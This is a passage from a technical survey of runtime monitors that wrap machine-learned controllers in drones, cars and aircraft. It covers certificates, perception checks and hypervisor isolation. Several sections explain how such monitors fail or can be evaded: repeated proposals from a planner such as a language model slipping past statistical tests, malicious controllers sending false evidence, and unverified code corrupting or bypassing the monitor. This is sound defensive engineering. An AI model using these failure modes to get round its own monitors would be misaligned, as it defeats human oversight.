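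Tightening the limit doesn't solve this. Suppose a car has 2.7 metres between its axles and should never exceed a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, it can steer by at most about 0.7 degrees. If the monitor applied that limit at every speed, the car's tightest turn would have a radius of 225 metres, and it could never leave the motorway by an ordinary junction. Fenn and colleagues accept that range checks may be necessary for machine-learned functions, but warn that these checks may not be enough to show that an output is safe in context.

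**Limits that depend on the current state.** The monitor can set a much better steering limit if it knows the car's speed v. In a simple model of steering, the sideways acceleration is v² tan(δ) / L, where δ is the steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. With an acceleration limit of 4 m/s² and L = 2.7 metres, tan(δ) can be at most 4 × 2.7 / v², which allows about 23 degrees at 5 metres per second and 0.7 degrees at 30. The drone's braking rule from the first section is also a check of this kind, and its formula uses both the speed and the distance to the fence.

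Such a check catches commands that are unsafe in the current situation but would be fine at another speed or in another place. The monitor needs trustworthy measurements of every quantity in the formula, and it misses any danger that the formula leaves out. For example, the steering limit keeps the car from skidding, but it would allow a gentle turn into a wall.

To detect a coming collision with a wall, the monitor needs a map that shows where the walls are. It also helps if the unverified function outputs a whole plan rather than a single command, because the monitor can then find a collision 200 metres ahead and reject the plan while there is still plenty of room to choose another. A check based only on braking distance would intervene much later and much more forcefully.

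The planner can take over some of the work by supplying a witness. For a building with a complicated outline, it could send a straight line that has one leg of the path on one side and the building on the other. The monitor then confirms that both ends of the leg are on the near side and all the building's corners on the far side. (An architecture called Certified Control uses the same idea of sending evidence along with each proposal.)

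A plan check misses anything that isn't on the map, and it relies on the vehicle following the plan. If wind can push the drone 3 metres off its path, the monitor has to add 3 metres to the required clearance. A clear path may still end in a courtyard with no room to turn around, so the plan should finish in a state from which the fallback works.

In the most demanding check, the monitor calculates the answer independently, at least roughly, and compares it with the output. Suppose a network predicts that an aircraft will need 900 metres of runway, and a range check accepts anything from 300 to 3,000 metres. The aircraft will touch down at 70 metres per second and can slow at 2 metres per second squared, so a simple formula gives 70² / (2 × 2) = 1,225 metres. If engineers have shown that the formula is accurate to within 15%, the answer should lie between about 1,040 and 1,410 metres, and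 the monitor rejects the network's figure even though it passes the range check.

The check cannot catch errors smaller than its tolerance. If the aircraft needs 1,250 metres and the network outputs 1,100, the figure passes. The check also misses errors that the two calculations share, such as a wrong touchdown speed from a sensor they both use.

Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor that checks an output using the known relation between input and output. That relation is often known for conventional software, but developers use neural networks mostly where nobody can write it down, so the monitor must use an approximation. A better approximation catches more errors but is harder to verify, and one as good as the network would make the network unnecessary. The check therefore suits functions whose output is easy to estimate roughly but hard to compute precisely.

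Timing can also cause problems. Fenn and colleagues warn that a machine-learned function may process its inputs faster than a conventional monitor does, so the two can fall out of sync. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its monitor is a tenth of a second behind, the monitor compares the network's output with a calculation for where the car was 3 metres earlier.

Fenn and colleagues also describe a monitor that uses its own sensors to check the surroundings instead of the network's output. For example, it could measure the light and, when it is too dark, disconnect a vision system trained in daylight. This catches only conditions in which the network is already known to do badly, and it would not detect errors the vision system makes in good light.

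### What happens when the function can try again

A monitor that is reliable for a single proposal can still let too many unsafe ones through if its test is statistical and the unverified function may submit another proposal after a rejection. Many modern planners can keep submitting proposals this way. A language model, for instance, can generate fifty plans as easily as one.

In the preprint *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate how a monitor's errors add up over repeated proposals. Suppose every proposal is unsafe and the monitor wrongly passes each one with an independent probability of 5%. The probability that it passes at least one of k proposals is then 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. This can happen whenever the function keeps producing different proposals, even if it isn't designed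 to fool the monitor.

These numbers depend heavily on whether the errors are independent. If one sensor error decides the result of every test, the tests all fail together, and fifty tries are no more dangerous than one. In the worst case, the errors never coincide, and their probabilities add.

| Proposals | Tests fail together | Tests are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
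| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

A real monitor probably falls somewhere between the first two columns, since its tests tend to share some sensor readings but not all of their errors. Designers who don't know how the errors are related would have to plan for the last column. A lower error rate helps, but repeated tries still raise the chance that an unsafe proposal passes. If a monitor wrongly passes one unsafe proposal in a million and the function gets fifty tries, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as one in 20,000.

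Wan and colleagues address this by certifying a whole set of allowed actions at once, before looking at any proposal. The monitor then passes a proposal if it is in the set and otherwise switches to the fallback. The designers have to limit the probability that the set contains any unsafe action.

This is the right quantity to control because, by their first theorem, the probability that the worst possible function gets an unsafe action through equals the probability that the set contains one. An unsafe action can only get through if it is in the set, and if the set contains one, a function that knows the true state of the system can find it and propose it. The number of tries no longer matters, because the theorem already assumes that the function picks the worst action available.

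The second half of the theorem extends this to a whole run. The probability of breaking a safety limit is at most the sum of the set's failure probabilities over all the cycles, plus whatever risk remains in the proof of the fallback. Developers can replace the function, even in mid-run, without changing that bound. (The theorem assumes that the function has no way around the monitor.)

The monitor builds such a set by considering every state consistent with its measurements and allowing only the actions that are safe in all of them. The drone in the first section was 9 metres from the fence and flying at 8 metres per second. With perfect measurements, any acceleration up to 0.97 metres per second squared was safe. If the true speed may be up to 0.1 metres per second higher than measured and the fence up to 0.1 metres closer, the monitor must allow for a drone doing 8.1 metres per second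 with 8.9 metres left. That drone has to brake at 0.54 metres per second squared or harder, so the allowed set runs from there to full braking at 4. However many commands the network tries, every one that passes is safe as long as the measurement errors stay within their limits.

All the statistical risk is now in those limits, and designers can make the same mistake with them as with the proposals. Wan and colleagues describe a system with 13 state variables, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges hold at once only 51% of the time. To be 95% sure of all of them without assuming independence, the designers need ranges about 47% wider, which leaves fewer actions in the allowed set.

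The monitor may let the function narrow the set but must never let it widen the set without proof. Wan and colleagues warn against skipping the check when the function reports high confidence. The monitor cannot check a confidence score, so the score cannot serve as a witness, and a function that always reported full confidence would never be checked.

Wan and colleagues' manuscript is marked as draft version 0.5 and reports no experiments. The arithmetic and the proof of the first theorem are simple enough to check by hand. It is less clear how many real wrappers have the problem. Wan and colleagues call proposal-by-proposal testing widely used, but they don't name a deployed system that relies on it. The theorem also sets a high bar, since it guards against a function that knows the true state better than the monitor does. (A second theorem limits what any monitor can achieve when its measurements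 cannot tell a safe state from a dangerous one.)

Repeated tries don't make a wrapper with exact checks less reliable. If the monitor has the drone's exact position and speed, the inequality gives the right result however many commands the network proposes. Filters already compute a set of allowed commands. The warning about repeated tries mainly applies to monitors that score each proposal with a learned model or a handful of random simulations.

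## What if the danger lies in what the system perceives?

The path check in the last section could not detect a crane missing from the drone's list of obstacles. This limitation matters most when the unverified function supplies the list. If a camera network in a driverless car misses a pedestrian, the monitor approves a path that runs into her.

Errors in the data a monitor uses carry over into its check. The monitor could also check the list of detected objects, but it would then have to find pedestrians in camera images, which is the task that required an unverified network in the first place.

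*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the Simplex architecture's assumption that the controller is the most complex part of the system. In a driverless car, perception is more complex than control and goes wrong more often. Both controllers in a Simplex design rely on the same software to turn raw sensor data into positions. That software is therefore part of the trusted base, everything that must work for the safety argument to hold.

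Like other machine-learned functions, perception has no written specification to verify it against, and the tools that prove properties of neural networks can't handle networks as large as the ones cars use. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same limit five years later.

### Why a simple second detector falls short

An obvious answer is to give the monitor a simple perception system of its own. Jackson and colleagues found this attractive at first, but concluded that it would not work for cars. They want a monitor to have three properties:

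- **Verifiable:** it is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- **Sensitive:** it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions, and doesn't merely make them less severe.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when the proposed action is a real risk.

A monitor can have any two of the three properties of being simple, sensitive and tolerant. One that never lets the car move is simple and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is simple and tolerant. Automatic emergency braking is fairly simple, but it may brake too late to avoid a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance, can be both sensitive and tolerant, but it relies on the car's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

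The main example is snow. A lidar scanner measures distances by timing laser pulses, and in a snowfall some of the pulses bounce off nearby flakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a scan has 1,000 points in the lane ahead. Falling snow accounts for 50 close points, and a motorcycle within the car's stopping distance would account for 40. A monitor that brakes at 30 close points would stop the car on an empty road whenever it snows, while one that brakes at 60 would let the car hit the motorcycle on a clear day.

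No single threshold works. The monitor would have to look at how the points are arranged, because a motorcycle's points lie close together and snowflakes are scattered. Jackson and colleagues expect that such a filter would make the monitor too complex to verify, and that cameras would add to the problem because they generally need neural networks. This is an engineering judgement, and their own figures for the snow filter leave some room for doubt.

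### Letting the main system supply the evidence

Their alternative, Certified Control, leaves perception to the main controller and makes it submit evidence with each proposed action. It relies on the difference between finding an answer and checking one. For lidar, the procedure has three steps:

1. The lidar unit signs each point cryptographically, so that the controller can select points but not invent or alter them.
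2. The controller removes the points that it classifies as snow. It arranges the rest in rows across the lane and sends them to the monitor in a "certificate", together with its proposal to continue ahead.
3. The monitor checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the rows cover the lane from edge to edge and from top to bottom, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large.

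Each lidar point is physical evidence that the space between the sensor and the point is empty, because the laser pulse travelled through that space and back. Any obstacle larger than the gaps between points would block at least one of the pulses in the certificate. The point from that pulse would be closer than the stopping distance, and the certificate would fail.

Suppose the largest allowed gap is 20 centimetres and a pile of branches half a metre wide lies on the road. If the controller includes the points on the branches, the monitor rejects the certificate because those points are too close. If the controller mistakes them for snow and leaves them out, the monitor rejects the certificate because it has a hole about half a metre wide. Snowflakes usually block isolated pulses, so leaving out their points creates only small holes.

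Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates despite the confetti when there was enough room ahead. When the researchers altered the controller to filter out the cables, the monitor rejected its certificates. They gave no error rates for these demonstrations. They also proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification, and used an automated theorem prover to check the argument about gaps for rows of up to 99 points.

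| Code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Monitor | 32 |
| Controller: code written to generate the certificate | 98 |
| Controller: library for finding neighbouring points | 739 |
| Controller: numerical library | 1,325 |

The controller has almost 70 times as much code as the monitor, but about 95% of it belongs to two general-purpose libraries. A simple search that checks every pair among 1,000 points makes about 500,000 comparisons, which is inefficient but needs only a few lines of code. A verified snow filter may therefore be possible.

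A more important advantage of the certificate over such a filter is that nobody has to show that points with few neighbours are always snow, because the monitor catches a filter that removes too much. A proof that the code removes every such point would not show that they are all snow.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that exceed the allowed gaps in both width and height, so the monitor can miss a thin pole and the car can hit it. The lidar's horizontal scan lines also spread out with distance. Lines 2 degrees apart in angle are 35 centimetres apart at 10 metres and more than a metre apart at 30 metres. When the car travels faster, the monitor has to check further ahead, where only larger obstacles are certain to be detected.

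The monitor also relies on the controller for the lane's position, so a certificate could show that the wrong strip of road is clear. The model car's lidar data was not signed either. Jackson and colleagues only timed the signing, and found that the simplest scheme could sign and verify 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds.

### Lane lines are harder to certify

Jackson and colleagues designed a second certificate to check the lane's position. It contains a camera image and the lane lines the controller inferred from it. The monitor tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart, then uses conventional image processing to look for matching marks in the image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, the monitor caught several wrong lane estimates. It also rejected correct lines when paint had faded or queuing cars hid the markings. Each check took about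 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for a real car.

The researchers implemented signing for camera images. They wrote four malicious controllers, which sent false lane lines, altered images, old images or nothing, and the monitor detected all four. But a signature only proves that the image came from the camera. A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line in an authentic image. Jackson and colleagues describe a Tesla that almost hit a barrier, presumably for this reason.

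Adding lidar helps with that case. The researchers raised one of two strips of tape above the floor, so that the pair still looked like a lane to the camera. The lidar points showed that one strip was not on the ground, and the monitor rejected the certificate. However, the controller also calculated where the ground was, and the monitor could not check the result. The ground calculation was therefore part of the trusted base, although Jackson and colleagues considered it too complex to verify easily.

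Lidar measures whether something is physically in the way, but a painted line marks the edge of a lane by what Jackson and colleagues call a social convention.

### A detector with a known limit

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the monitor its own perception. The car's neural networks drive, while a conventional lidar algorithm looks for obstacles. If it finds a dangerous one that the networks missed, the wrapper brakes the car to a full stop. The algorithm only has to detect an obstacle, which is much easier than identifying it.

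The safety argument depends on the algorithm being certain to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height y is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm's settings. This gives the car a maximum safe speed. The table below uses invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres for a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

| Height of the smallest obstacle to avoid | Certain to be detected within | Maximum safe speed |
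|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 10 m | 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) |
| 0.9 m | 30 m | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| 1.5 m | 60 m | 24 m/s (86 km/h) |

So a monitor can be verifiable and sensitive, within limits that its designers can state. But it lacks tolerance, as one would expect from Jackson and colleagues' argument. The lidar algorithm has no information about lanes, so it treats a car parked in the next lane much like one parked straight ahead.

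Synergistic Simplex, the 2026 successor, tries to fix this by letting the wrapper use the network's estimate of the lanes. The wrapper still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues compared the designs in a driving simulator, with a stationary obstacle, no traffic and good weather. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle in place. They ran each combination ten times.

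| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs that finished the route |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With the obstacle in the next lane, no design had a collision, but Perception Simplex made nuisance stops in nine of ten runs. Using lane information prevented most of these stops, although the runs that finished took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

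When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both wrappers stopped the car every time, which ended the run. Synergistic Simplex has a second feature for this situation. The wrapper sends the planner the obstacle's location and lets it plan again before braking. The network in the first simulator could not accept this information, so Bansal and colleagues tested the feature separately with another planner. The car got past the obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

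### Can a wrapper safely use unverified data?

The wrapper can use a network's output without bringing the circularity back if the output comes from a function that is independent of the one the wrapper supervises, meaning that neither function feeds the other. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds under this condition. Lane detection meets it, but a preprocessing step that feeds the network's obstacle detector does not, because a single fault in that step could cause errors in both the network and the wrapper.

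The guarantee applies only when the lane estimate is correct. This limit matters when lane and obstacle detection fail together, although Bansal and colleagues argue that it makes no difference, because a car with a wrong lane estimate is in danger anyway, much as it would be with faulty brakes.

Suppose a lane error and a missed obstacle occur together. Assume the lane error has a 30% chance of causing an accident through the planner and a 50% chance of misleading the wrapper, and the missed obstacle has an 80% chance of causing an accident. Under Bansal and colleagues' formulas, the probability of an accident is 86% with the network alone, 30% with Perception Simplex and 58% with Synergistic Simplex. They call the added risk of Synergistic Simplex marginal, but they don't estimate these probabilities for a real car.

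Their definition of independence also allows the two functions to share sensors, as they do in this experiment. Low sun could then impair both functions at once. Perception Simplex would still brake for the missed pedestrian, but Synergistic Simplex might place her in the wrong lane and only release the throttle.

Both designs also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. The guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away from the car, which covers much motorway driving, but not for a pedestrian crossing the road.

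### Measuring the same quantity another way

Taxiing an aircraft is a more favourable case. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes a neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway by estimating from camera images where the centreline is. Safety depends on the cross-track error, the sideways distance between the aircraft and the centreline.

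The network is no easier to verify than a car's. A similar one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It reduces 216,000 numbers from each image to two, the cross-track error and the heading error. Other instruments can estimate the cross-track error without a neural network.

The Collins wrapper has three conventional monitors for this. One adds up the velocities from satellite positioning, one finds the centreline in an image with traditional edge and pattern detection, and one adds up accelerations from the inertial sensors. A selector uses whichever estimate has the highest confidence. If the aircraft is likely to stray too far, the wrapper slows or halts it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary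 stops on the runway.

The monitors have to be used together because their errors grow over time. An error of 0.05 metres per second in the sideways velocity puts the estimated position off by 3 metres after a minute. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the sideways acceleration puts it off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The wrapper therefore uses the inertial monitor only when the other two are unavailable, and resets the satellite-based estimate whenever the image-based monitor has a good view of the centreline.

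The Collins team deliberately trained networks badly to provoke errors. One network learned only from morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, in different light. Another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In the runs that Cofer presents, the wrapper slowed or halted the aircraft in time. He gives no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often it would fail.

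The monitors also fail for different reasons. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists hidden or invisible centreline markings among the causes of a taxiing aircraft straying too far. Worn paint would affect both the network and the image-based monitor, but not the satellite-based one.

Adding a second network is less helpful. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) analyses two taxiing networks in a flight simulator. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. The paper's wrapper selects whichever network performs better in the current situation. But to choose based on the aircraft's position, the wrapper needs that position as an input, and the networks' outputs can't show which network is right.

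### Can a monitor detect unfamiliar inputs?

The badly trained networks failed because the light differed from the light in their training images. A monitor could try to detect such differences without checking the network's answer. If an image is too unlike the training data, the fallback takes over.

Fenn and colleagues point out that many detectors of unfamiliar images are themselves machine-learned, so they have the same verification problem as the network. These learned detectors generally have no equivalent of the formula that specifies what Bansal and colleagues' lidar detector is certain to find.

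The alternative is to check the surroundings with separate sensors, as with the light measurement in the last section. To do this, engineers have to write down the network's operational domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Fenn and colleagues doubt that anyone can define this domain completely for perception.

Familiar-looking inputs can also cause errors. A network might miss a pedestrian in an image that closely resembles thousands of its training images. Fenn and colleagues call such inputs "surprises" and note that monitors for them are hard to specify because nobody knows about them in advance.

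Simple input checks are still useful. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam et al., 2023) describes a parcel-delivery vehicle that makes an emergency stop if its camera image is too blurred. A short program can measure sharpness, but a sharp image of something entirely new passes the test. The general design also includes a monitor for situations unlike those developers have tested, but the delivery project did not implement it. To avoid collisions, the vehicle relies on a separate lidar check for obstacles in a zone around it.

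False alarms limit learned detectors too. If a camera takes ten images a second and the detector wrongly rejects 1% of them, a false alarm occurs about every ten seconds. To limit false alarms to one in 100 hours, the detector could wrongly reject no more than one image in 3.6 million. Designers can require several rejections in a row before raising an alarm, but this delays the response to a real problem.

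Cofer's design gives such a detector a smaller role. It checks whether the camera images resemble the training data and helps the wrapper decide when the aircraft can resume after slowing down or halting. The conventional monitors are still responsible for stopping the aircraft. A wrong result from the detector could let the aircraft resume too early, but the other monitors could stop it again.

### Replacing doubtful values with the worst case

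Some networks output a measure of uncertainty with each estimate. Fenn and colleagues examine a pattern called value overriding, which Groß and colleagues proposed for cars in 2022. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the wrapper replaces the estimate with a safe worst-case value.

Road friction is a good candidate for a worst-case assumption. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 25 metres to stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8, not counting reaction time. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it needs about 204 metres. If the network's estimate of friction is uncertain, the wrapper can treat the road as icy and slow the car to about 7 metres per second, from which it can stop in about 25 metres even on ice.

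Assuming the worst case works only if a worst-case value exists and the car can still do something useful under that assumption. A car can assume the worst-case friction and still drive. But the worst-case position of a pedestrian is directly in front of the bumper, and a car that always assumed this would never move.

The wrapper also depends on the reported uncertainty, which may be wrong when it matters most. If the network classifies ice as dry road and the reported uncertainty is very low, the wrapper leaves the wrong value in place. Fenn and colleagues say this can happen with misleading inputs and inputs unlike the training data.

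Groß and colleagues also propose versions that accept more uncertainty when the situation carries little risk. Somebody then has to establish that the risk is low, and Fenn and colleagues observe that this is often itself a perception problem. In those cases, the wrapper that is supposed to assure the system's perception would need perception that had already been assured.

They consider the pattern unlikely to be acceptable in aviation in its current form, especially for critical functions. Aviation's fail-safe principles require margins for unforeseen conditions, and the pattern reduces those margins to improve performance. A wrapper could avoid the problem by always assuming ice, which requires no uncertainty estimate, but the car would then drive slowly even on dry roads.

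### What no monitor can decide

Jackson and colleagues' snow problem is about how much code the monitor needs. A different problem arises when the sensor data doesn't show whether an object is dangerous. As they acknowledge, a paper bag and a falling rock of the same size can block the same lidar points. No program, however complex, can use those points alone to tell the two apart.

Wan and colleagues' second theorem measures how much this costs. Take two situations and an action that is safe in the first and unsafe in the second, such as driving on when the object ahead is a bag or a rock. Three quantities matter:

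- α is the probability, in the dangerous situation, that the monitor's set of allowed actions contains an unsafe one.
- β is the probability, in the safe situation, that the monitor blocks the safe action.
- δ measures how different the sensor data are in the two situations. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event in the data, so it is 0 when the data are indistinguishable and 1 when they never overlap.

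The theorem states that α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts with the case where the object is a rock, in which the monitor lets the car drive on with probability at most α. The data for a bag differ from the data for a rock by at most δ, so if the object is a bag, the monitor lets the car drive on with probability at most α + δ. That probability is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

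With lidar alone, δ is 0, so the monitor lets the car drive at rocks as often as it lets the car past bags. If it may wrongly let the car drive at only one rock in 1,000, it can let the car past at most one bag in 1,000.

Suppose that the designers add a radar that returns a strong echo from 99% of rocks and 2% of bags. (These figures are also invented.) This raises δ to 0.97. A monitor that passes everything without a strong echo lets the car drive at 1% of rocks and past 98% of bags. Here α is 0.01 and β is 0.02, so the three quantities add up to 1, and no monitor with this data can lower α without raising β, or the reverse.

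A high δ doesn't guarantee a good monitor at every level of risk. If the designers want α to be 0.001, the theorem's limit on how many bags the car can get past is still 97.1%. But one rock in 100 gives no strong radar echo, so the monitor would have to block nine in ten of the objects that give no strong echo. The car would then get past fewer than 10% of bags.

Taking more readings helps only if the two situations produce different data. If they don't, Wan and colleagues show that no amount of observation makes a difference. That leaves three ways to operate safely:

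1. **Rule out the dangerous situation in advance.** A vehicle on a fenced site with no overhead rock face doesn't have to consider falling rocks.
2. **Choose an action that is safe in both situations.** The car can drive around the object, if there is room, without establishing what it is.
3. **Use the fallback.** If no proposed action is safe in both situations, the car stops.

### Which perception tasks become checkable?

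An added sensor makes a perception task checkable if it measures the quantity that matters for safety, engineers can bound the measurement error, and short code can turn the readings into a decision. The designs above vary widely in how well they meet these requirements.

| What the system must perceive | Added measurement | What the monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's distance from the centreline | Satellite positioning and a runway database | The network's estimate, within the error of the positioning |
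| Whether the road ahead is clear | Lidar | That there is no obstacle above a size that increases with distance |
| Where the lane is | Lidar points on the painted lines | That the lines are on the ground, if the monitor knows where the ground is |
| Whether an object is a bag or a rock | Possibly radar | A probability, unless the two always give different readings |
| Whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road | None in these designs | Nothing, without an assumption about how people behave |

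Designers can sometimes move a task from one row to another. A car doesn't need to recognize a bag if it stops for every object of that size, though it will also stop for a lot of litter. Lane detection becomes more like taxiing if the car has an accurate map and reliable positioning. Changing the surroundings can also help. Jackson and colleagues suggest that driverless cars might simply require better road markings.

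The last row is the hardest because it depends on information that doesn't exist yet. Lidar can measure exactly where a pedestrian is standing, but not whether she will step out. If she is 1 metre from the car's path and walks at 1.5 metres per second, she can reach it in two-thirds of a second. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 1 metre per second or less, which is slower than she walks.

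## What does a clean partition between verified and unverified code require?

The checks in the last two sections work only if every command passes through the monitor and nothing alters the monitor's code or data. Ordinary computers don't guarantee either condition. Suppose the drone's network and its monitor are parts of one program, and a bug in the network's code accidentally overwrites the stored position of the fence, moving it 50 metres outwards. The monitor then checks every command against the wrong fence, and the drone flies out of the field.

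In a clean partition, the unverified code can reach the actuators only through the monitor (the no-bypass rule), and it cannot corrupt, delay or starve the verified code. Fenn and colleagues ask for assurance that no failure of a machine-learned function can cause its monitor to fail. They think isolation could achieve this in principle, but are unsure whether anyone can show that the monitor detects every failure of the function.

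Computer security has had a similar requirement since the 1970s. A reference monitor decides whether a program may access a resource, such as a file. The system must invoke the monitor on every access, programs must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse completely.

A vehicle such as a drone also needs its monitor to finish each check on time, because the vehicle keeps moving during the check. A reference monitor that controls access to a file can be slow without leaking secrets, because the file stays closed until the check is done.

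### How unverified code can interfere

Memory is the easiest channel to close. A processor's memory management unit checks every memory access against a table of the addresses the running program may use. If the network and the monitor are separate programs with separate tables, the stray write causes an error that stops the network's program, and the fence doesn't change.

Devices need their own table. A camera or network card often writes data to memory without going through the processor, at an address its driver supplies. A faulty camera driver can therefore make the camera overwrite the monitor's data, even if the driver's own code cannot access that data. Many chips have a second unit, the IOMMU, which checks accesses by devices in the same way.

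Any code that can reach the motor controller's port can command the motors. The no-bypass rule therefore requires that the motor driver run on the verified side and that the network's table not include the port.

A network stuck in a loop can also keep the processor so busy that the check never runs. Avionics engineers deal with this through ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that run several functions on one aircraft computer. Each function runs in its own partition, with its own memory and fixed time windows in a repeating schedule. In a 100-millisecond schedule, the wrapper might have the first 10 milliseconds and the network the other 90. When a window ends, the operating system stops whatever is running, even if it hasn't finished. The partitions exchange data only through ports that engineers define in advance.

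This adds delay. A position reading that arrives just after the wrapper's window closes waits 90 milliseconds for the next window, and a drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 0.72 metres in that time. Designers have to either move the monitor's boundary inwards to allow for that distance or use a shorter schedule.

On a multicore chip, scheduling the cores is not enough, because the network and the monitor can run on different cores and still compete for the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and for the bus to main memory. Suppose reading a value takes 2 nanoseconds from the cache and 100 from main memory. A path check that reads 5,000 values spends 10 microseconds reading them if they are all in the cache. If the network's millions of weights have displaced those values from the cache, reading them takes 500 microseconds, or longer if other cores are using the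 bus, so the check may produce a correct result too late.

Engineers can reserve part of the cache for the monitor and limit how much memory traffic the other cores generate. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that does both.

Graphics processors, which run most large networks, have less predictable timing than CPU cores. Nesti and colleagues note that using a graphics processor shortens a network's average response time but makes its delays highly variable, especially when several networks share the processor. On many embedded chips, the graphics processor also shares main memory with the cores, so it can slow down a monitor that runs only on the cores. Designers can keep verified code off the graphics processor, limit the processor's memory traffic if the chip allows this, and treat a late answer from the network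 as a failed check.

Shared inputs are easy to overlook. Many sensors accept settings as well as sending data. If the network's software switches an accelerometer from a range of ±2 g to ±4 g, the same raw reading now represents twice the acceleration. A monitor that still assumes the old range gets half the true value. The verified side should therefore control the sensors and pass copies of their data to the network. (If the sensor itself fails, both sides still get the same wrong data.)

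### The operating system underneath

The operating system sets up the memory tables and the schedule, so a fault in it can break the whole partition. A 32-line monitor like the one in Certified Control is small enough to analyse, but Linux, with tens of millions of lines, is too large.

*S3A* (2012) notes that early Simplex designs ran all their components as application software, so safety also depended on the operating system and on the middleware that connects programs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) likewise notes that if a fault in the operating system crashes the fallback or the monitor, the design no longer protects the machine.

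One remedy is to put a much smaller program underneath. A separation kernel does little except divide a computer into compartments that behave like separate machines and communicate only through channels engineers listed in advance. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware and does much the same for whole operating systems, so Linux can run in one compartment and a small real-time system in another. Nesti and colleagues mention an earlier project that used seL4, a kernel known for its computer-checked proofs, to separate trusted from untrusted software in drones. The kernel or hypervisor becomes part of the trusted base, so someone has to verify it too.

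### A partition on one chip

Nesti and colleagues built their design around the CLARE hypervisor and first used it to balance a pendulum on the end of a rotating arm. A small neural network ran under Linux on three of the chip's processor cores, while the monitor and the fallback ran on the fourth under the real-time operating system Erika3.

Linux had no access to the motor or the position sensors. In each 4-millisecond cycle, the verified side read the sensors, sent the pendulum's state to the network through one port and collected the network's command from another. A monitor checked every 2 milliseconds whether the fallback could still recover the pendulum from its current state and whether the network's message was fresh.

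In 10,000 measurements, the round trip through Linux and the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest came within 0.03 milliseconds of the limit. At one measurement per cycle, that covers only 40 seconds of operation, and a longer run could well exceed the limit. An overrun would not be dangerous in itself, because the monitor's freshness check would fail and the monitor would switch to the fallback. On the verified side, each step that Nesti and colleagues timed took less than 4 microseconds.

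Their second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor using lidar and a camera. Each side had its own Ethernet and USB ports, and the motors connected to a port on the safe side. The two sides exchanged data through two areas of shared memory, each writable by only one side. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the wrapper triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle.

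Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands over an internet connection. The wrapper limited the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision. But the altered commands still reached the monitor normally, and the researchers concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. A harder test would have the Linux side flood the memory bus, or try to reach the motor port, while the researchers measured the effect on the other side. They report no such test, so the case for isolation depends mainly on the hypervisor's design.

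The rover's safe side was also much less verifiable than the pendulum's. It ran a stripped-down Linux, the robotics middleware ROS2 and ready-made software from the makers of the lidar and the rover, because these had the drivers. The hypervisor protected this side from the neural network, but it did not protect the monitor from its own operating system. Both neural networks were small enough to run without a graphics processor, so the experiments did not test that channel.

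### Separate hardware

A hypervisor cannot fully separate two functions unless the chip they run on also separates them. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) warns that the cores of most commercial multicore chips share too much hardware for strong isolation. For example, a fault on a core with the highest privileges might change the power or clock settings of the whole chip. Jagtap and colleagues conclude that full isolation requires two separate boards.

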